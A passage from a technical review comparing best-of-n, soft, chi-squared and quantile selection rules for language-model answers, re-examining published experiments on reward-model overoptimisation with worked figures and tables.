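| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.51% | 84.47% | 83.91% | 84.27% | 0.36 points |

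These accuracies are averages over n from 20 to 200. Soft selection kept between 86% and 93% of the improvement that hard selection made over a single sample. The earlier Gaussian argument predicts some loss.

The uncalibrated column shows the best of several best-of-n baselines, which scored answers with one model or with the plain sum of all four. Soft selection beats this column for three of the four reference models, but that isn't evidence that softness improves accuracy, because the soft rule had calibrated weights and these baselines didn't. With Gemma-3-1B, calibration raised the accuracy of hard selection by 3.39 points and softness then lowered it by 2.63, which leaves the soft rule 0.76 points ahead of the uncalibrated baseline.

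The weights matter more than the choice between soft and hard selection. Compared with calibrated hard selection, setting every weight to 1 lowered accuracy by 7.3 points for Gemma-3-1B, 10.0 for Qwen2 and 5.4 for Qwen3, and made no difference for Phi-3.5. With the covariance shortcut described earlier, Gemma-3-1B scored 43.44%, slightly worse than with no selection.

Even the small accuracy loss from soft selection comes partly from a setting, the calibration penalty on large weights. This penalty was 0.00001 times the sum of the squared weights. For Gemma-3-1B, the calibrated weights were about 0, 2.6, 10.2 and 33.9, giving a penalty equivalent to 1.3 points of accuracy. Doubling the weights would have made selection roughly twice as sharp but added another 3.8 points of penalty, more than the 2.63 points that fully hard selection gains on the test questions. The added penalty would also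 have exceeded the gain from hard selection for the other three reference models. Sharpening the rule further was therefore unlikely to improve the calibration score, although it would probably have made selection more accurate.

The smaller differences may also be due to chance. The test set had 1,119 questions, so 0.36 points is about four questions and 2.63 points is about 29. If the paired differences between the two rules had a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, the 95% interval would be ±1.8 points, and only the Gemma-3-1B result would be clearly above zero. All four differences have the same sign, but they come from the same questions, so they are not fully independent evidence.

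Wang and colleagues' ScienceQA experiment doesn't isolate the effect of softness, because its soft and hard rules also score answers differently. The experiment paired an image-and-text model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with artificial reward models of varying accuracy. The soft rule was a tuned mixture of the two models, while the hard rule always followed the reward model and ignored LLaVA. As the reward model got worse, the hard rule's accuracy fell by the same amount, while the mixture's levelled off near that of LLaVA alone. With a reward model that is 50% accurate, the hard rule is also 50% accurate, while always taking LLaVA's most probable letter gives 66.1%. Both of these rules are hard, so the 16-point gap between them comes entirely from the choice of score.

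### Gains over best-of-n at the same n

Khalaf and colleagues report that soft selection does better than best-of-n, which would be a negative cost. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and used a reward model's scores as the true reward. Their proxy kept most of these scores but reversed the order of the top-scored answers, so that better answers among them received lower proxy rewards. With the top 5% reversed, tuned soft selection beat best-of-n by about 10% for n of 50 or more.

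That comparison uses the same n for both methods. For each n, soft selection used the best of 150 values of λ between 0 and 20, while best-of-n had no other setting to tune. The true reward of best-of-n was already falling as n grew, so a developer using best-of-n would have chosen a smaller n.

The size of the gain also depends on an unusual measure. Khalaf and colleagues recorded how often the chosen answer's true reward exceeded a random answer's by at least 10%. This threshold can turn small differences in quality into large differences in the success rate. The formula in their appendix still puts the answer with the highest proxy reward at about the 95th percentile of true reward, so at very large n no rule could beat best-of-n by more than about 5 percentile points. The reported 10% must therefore depend on the measure, or on a more severe flaw than the formula describes.

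A simpler example in the same paper has an exact solution. Khalaf and colleagues let the true reward at percentile x be proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled so that its highest value is 1. True reward then rises until about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. The expected true reward of best-of-n is

$$\frac{n}{C(n+12)(n+13)}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{13}\left(\frac{12}{13}\right)^{12}.$$

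The tilt's expected true reward takes a short numerical calculation:

| Method | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| Best-of-80 | 0.318 |
| Best-of-12 | 0.679 |
| Exponential tilt, best λ (about 13) | 0.666 |

The tuned tilt scores 35 points higher than best-of-80 and 1.4 points lower than best-of-12. Soft best-of-n could make up those 1.4 points if the developer also tuned n.

Khalaf and colleagues' second experiment is more realistic and compares the peaks. It uses 800 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for simulating human feedback, with 12,600 stored answers to each. A large reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true reward. The researchers trained much smaller proxy models, with 44 million parameters, on between 10,000 and 80,000 of the large model's preferences, and made 25% of the labels wrong for half of the proxies. Four random seeds for each combination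 gave 32 proxies.

When best-of-n showed reward hacking, soft selection with a well-chosen λ reached the same maximum true reward, and Khalaf and colleagues don't claim it went higher. Its advantage was that true reward then stayed almost flat as n grew, while it fell under best-of-n. A developer who has tuned λ can therefore choose too large an n without losing much. But choosing λ required the same true rewards that would have identified the best n.

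Some proxies were so poor that any selection lowered true reward, and the best choice was no selection (n = 1 or λ = 0). With a few other proxies, true reward was flat or falling at small and medium n but rose at large n, so anyone who tested only small and medium n would have chosen too little selection.

The theoretical work divides in the same way. Aminian and colleagues' argument for a best λ is about gains at equal n, while Sriraman and Block's worst-case result is about gains over well-tuned best-of-n.

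### Why chi-squared selection appeared to saturate early

Hsu and colleagues make the strongest claim that mild selection wastes good candidates. They tested best-of-n, soft selection and chi-squared selection, and report that chi-squared selection resists reward hacking but "saturates early", so that extra candidates soon stop improving its results. They propose a method called Best-of-Tails (BoT), which chooses a rule between soft and chi-squared selection for each prompt:

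1. Draw N candidates and scale their proxy rewards to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take the K highest scores, where K is about √N, and measure how closely they crowd towards 1. The measure, called the Hill estimator, is the average of ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)) over these K scores, where r is the score and s is the next score below the top K. Call the result κ.
3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts.
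4. Pick a candidate with probability proportional to

$$\left[1 + (\alpha - 1)\frac{r}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha - 1)}.$$

As α approaches 1, this weight becomes the exponential weight used in soft selection. At α = 2, it is linear in the reward, as in chi-squared selection. In this paper, λ divides the reward, so a large λ means mild selection.

κ comes from a model in which the share of answers scoring within a distance u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). The share within 0.1 of the maximum is 10% at κ = 1, 79% at κ = 10, and one in ten billion at κ = 0.1. Hsu and colleagues argue for mild selection when many answers score near the maximum and for greedy selection when high scores are rare.

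The weak point of this argument is that κ depends only on proxy rewards, which don't show whether the high scores are right. If a reward model gives most answers middling scores but badly overrates one rare kind, high scores are rare and BoT wrongly selects greedily. BoT will help only if scoring errors tend to be more common when many answers score near the top.

Hsu and colleagues used three reference models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion. They tested every pairing on GSM8K, on 512 harder competition problems from the MATH benchmark, and on about 200 university-level mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For each prompt, they stored 4,096 answers sampled at temperature 1 and drew sets of 1 to 1,024 from them. A further test on AlpacaFarm used 12,600 answers per prompt and brought the total to 40 combinations.

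All the rules used the same N. The paper doesn't state the λ behind its main figures, and it varies λ in only one test, which used GSM8K answers from Gemma-2-2B, scored by the 8-billion-parameter reward model, at N = 1,024. The rules converged at large λ, because every rule then picks almost at random. At small λ, soft selection approached best-of-n, while chi-squared selection's results stayed stable.

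#### The missing cutoff

That stability probably comes from the formula. Hsu and colleagues' equation for chi-squared selection weights each answer by r/λ, without the cutoff in Huang and colleagues' version. Dividing every weight by the same λ doesn't change the selection probabilities, so λ has no effect there. Hsu and colleagues' algorithm uses 1 + r/λ instead, so λ does affect the probabilities, but every answer still gets a positive weight.

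A proof in the appendix mentions a shift that makes the weights average 1, but it requires the shift to be zero or positive. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the unshifted weights average more than 1, so the shift has to be negative.

The effect is large. The next table gives the mean percentile of the answer each rule selects when scores are percentiles and the number of candidates is unlimited.

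| λ | Soft selection | Chi-squared, algorithm as printed | Chi-squared with the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.556 | 0.583 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.639 | 0.851 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.663 | 0.953 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.666 | 0.985 |

However small λ is, the mean percentile of the answers the printed rule selects can't exceed 0.667, the mean for best-of-2. This rule is equivalent to true chi-squared selection with β equal to λ plus the prompt's average reward. With these scores, reducing λ from 1 to 0.001 reduces β only from 1.5 to 0.501, so the sweep never reaches a greedy setting.

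The printed rule also saturates quickly as N grows. With λ near zero, its mean percentile is 0.59 for two candidates and 0.66 for 16, and going from 16 to 1,024 adds less than one percentile point. With real reward models, the limit may be lower. For example, if a prompt's scaled scores average 0.7 and the highest is 0.9, no answer's probability can rise by more than 29%.

Omitting the cutoff also affects the theory. When many answers crowd near the top, Hsu and colleagues' formula for the gain in proxy reward approaches 1/(2κ) as λ shrinks, while the largest possible gain is about 1/κ. Their version of chi-squared selection therefore never gets more than half of the available gain. They interpret this limit as robustness. With the cutoff, the gain would approach 1/κ, and the risk from wrong scores would grow too.

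The code promised in the paper would settle whether the experiments used the printed formula. The λ sweep suggests that they did, because with the cutoff, selection would have gone from almost none to very strong over that range, and the results would probably have changed noticeably.

#### Different strengths at the same λ

Even with correct formulas, using one λ for every rule would match them poorly. At λ = 0.01, the value Hsu and colleagues fixed when they varied κ₀, soft selection has the same mean percentile as best-of-99 in this example. The printed chi-squared rule is close to best-of-2. BoT at α = 1.5, the α it uses for a prompt with the median κ, has a mean percentile of 0.745, close to best-of-3. Comparing the three at this λ therefore mostly compares strong selection with two kinds of weak selection.

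For BoT, the more useful comparison is with best-of-n at its best n, which readers can find in the plots because they show every n from 1 to 1,024. Hsu and colleagues say that BoT had the highest true reward in some combinations, including answers from Mistral-7B on MATH. In others, it only matched best-of-n or came close to chi-squared selection. The paper plots these results but gives no table of accuracies, so small differences are hard to judge. On about 200 MMLU questions, a paired difference would have a 95% interval of about ±4 points if the per-question differences had a standard deviation of 0.3.

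None of this measures how much chi-squared selection reduces capability after a developer has tuned it. The best evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who proposed the rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that the rule's accuracy in their experiments didn't fall as N grew, but seldom exceeded that of best-of-n at its best N. We would expect no fall at a fixed β, because the rule then approaches a fixed distribution as N grows. The lack of a gain over best-of-n is consistent with Huang and colleagues' theory for right-or-wrong answers.

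*From Curiosity to Caution* also calls chi-squared selection "overly conservative", but its main experiments don't include that rule. A rule can fail to beat tuned hard selection without losing much accuracy to it.

### Changing the scores instead of the rule

The method in *From Curiosity to Caution*, called caution, lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers and then takes the maximum:

1. Generate typical answers with the reference model, run them through the reward model and record its internal features at one layer.
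2. Train a small network to predict those features.
3. For each new candidate, measure the network's squared prediction error. A large error suggests an unusual answer.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the proxy reward and return the candidate with the highest result.

The paper describes caution as pessimism, a word other authors use for chi-squared selection. But caution is best-of-n with a different score, so the paper's results can't show how much mild selection reduces capability. They show how much a better score can improve hard selection, and how much the choice of N affects the reported improvement.

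The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, with up to 512 candidates per problem. Plain best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with all 512 candidates. Caution peaked at 82.6% and fell to 81.1%.

| Comparison | Plain best-of-n | Caution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each at its best N | 79.3% | 82.6% | +3.3 points |
| Both at N = 512 | 71.5% | 81.1% | +9.6 points |
| Plain at N = 512, caution at its best N | 71.5% | 82.6% | +11.1 points |

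The paper's text reports gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, which are the first and last rows expressed as relative changes. The last row compares one method at its best N with the other at its worst large N, so it is weak evidence about either method.

The choice of N can even determine whether the penalty appears to raise or lower accuracy. The paper also tested a version in which the small network predicts the features of a random, untrained network instead of the reward model's. Increasing the penalty's share of the combined score from 0 to 0.8 raised accuracy at N = 512 from 71.2% to 74.9%, but lowered the highest accuracy at any N from 78.9% to 78.1%. A report limited to N = 512 would therefore show a gain of 3.7 points, even though a developer who tuned N would lose 0.8 points.

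With the reward model's own features, the same change raised accuracy by 9.8 points at N = 512 and by 3.2 points at the peak. This penalty therefore seems to add information, while the random version mostly stops best-of-n from selecting too hard. Caution also used data that plain best-of-n did not, because its small network trained on answers to GSM8K's training problems.

The results on two harder benchmarks are less reliable. On MATH-500, plain best-of-n peaked at 11.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7% at N = 512. Ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most familiar answer gave higher peaks, 13.6% on MATH-500 and 22.9% on BIG-Bench Hard.

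These accuracies are suspiciously low. The tests included N = 1, so a single sample was right at most about 11.5% of the time on MATH-500. Tang and colleagues' smaller Llama model reached 50.8% on the same problems with 256 candidates. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks are multiple choice, where random guessing should score well above 1.7%. Many answers may have been marked wrong for their format because of the prompt or the grader. The paper's case study supports this explanation, because it describes the reward model as favouring long answers that ignored the required format and caution as favouring answers that followed it. If format was the problem, part of the measured difference on these benchmarks reflects formatting rather than reasoning.

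### Estimating the cost of a quantile rule

None of these four papers tests a quantilizer or top-k-of-n selection on a language model. But a published curve of best-of-n accuracy is enough to predict whether top-k selection raises or lowers accuracy, and to estimate by how much.

Suppose accuracy rises by d points each time n doubles, and does so steadily over a wide range of n. For large n, top-k-of-n is then less accurate than best-of-n by about

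$$\frac{d}{\ln 2}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{k}\right) \text{ points.}$$

On a logarithmic scale, the candidate ranked j + 1 is on average 1/j further from the 100th percentile than the candidate ranked j. A steady change in true reward with each doubling of n means that true reward is linear on that scale. Averaging over the top k candidates gives the sum in the formula.

If accuracy rises by 2 points per doubling, top-2-of-n loses 1.4 points and top-4-of-n loses 3.1. If accuracy falls by 2 points per doubling, d is negative and top-k selection gains the same amounts.

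In *From Curiosity to Caution*, for example, the accuracy of plain best-of-n on GSM8K fell by 7.7 points between its peak and N = 512. If the peak was at N = 16 and the fall was steady, accuracy dropped 1.54 points per doubling. Top-4-of-512 would then beat best-of-512 by about 2.4 points. Top-16-of-512 would beat it by 5.3 and be right 76.8% of the time, still 2.5 points below best-of-16. A quantile rule would again look much better than hard selection at the same n, but slightly worse than hard selection at its best n.

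This estimate fails near a peak, where the curve bends. It also can't replace a direct test when the reward model's errors are in a narrow band at the very top, because a curve measured at a few values of n may not show them. An author with a stored pool can avoid both problems by calculating the exact accuracy of top-k-of-n.

### The experiments side by side

In the table, a positive difference means that the method in the second column was more accurate than hard selection.

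| Experiment | Method tested | What the comparison held equal | Tuning | Difference from hard selection | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GSM8K | Soft selection | Candidates, scores and weights | Weights tuned for soft selection, with a penalty on large weights | −0.4 to −2.6 points | Softness, partly due to the penalty |
| Khalaf and colleagues, one Reddit post | Soft selection | n | λ tuned at each n | About +10% from n = 50 | Best-of-n past its best n |
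| Khalaf and colleagues, AlpacaFarm | Soft selection | Each rule at its peak | λ and n both tuned | About zero | No clear difference between the rules |
| Hsu and colleagues, 40 combinations | Chi-squared selection | N | λ unstated for the main figures | Levels off early | Probably the missing cutoff |
| *From Curiosity to Caution*, GSM8K | Hard selection with corrected scores | Each method at its best N | Penalty weight varied in a separate test | +3.3 points | Better scores |
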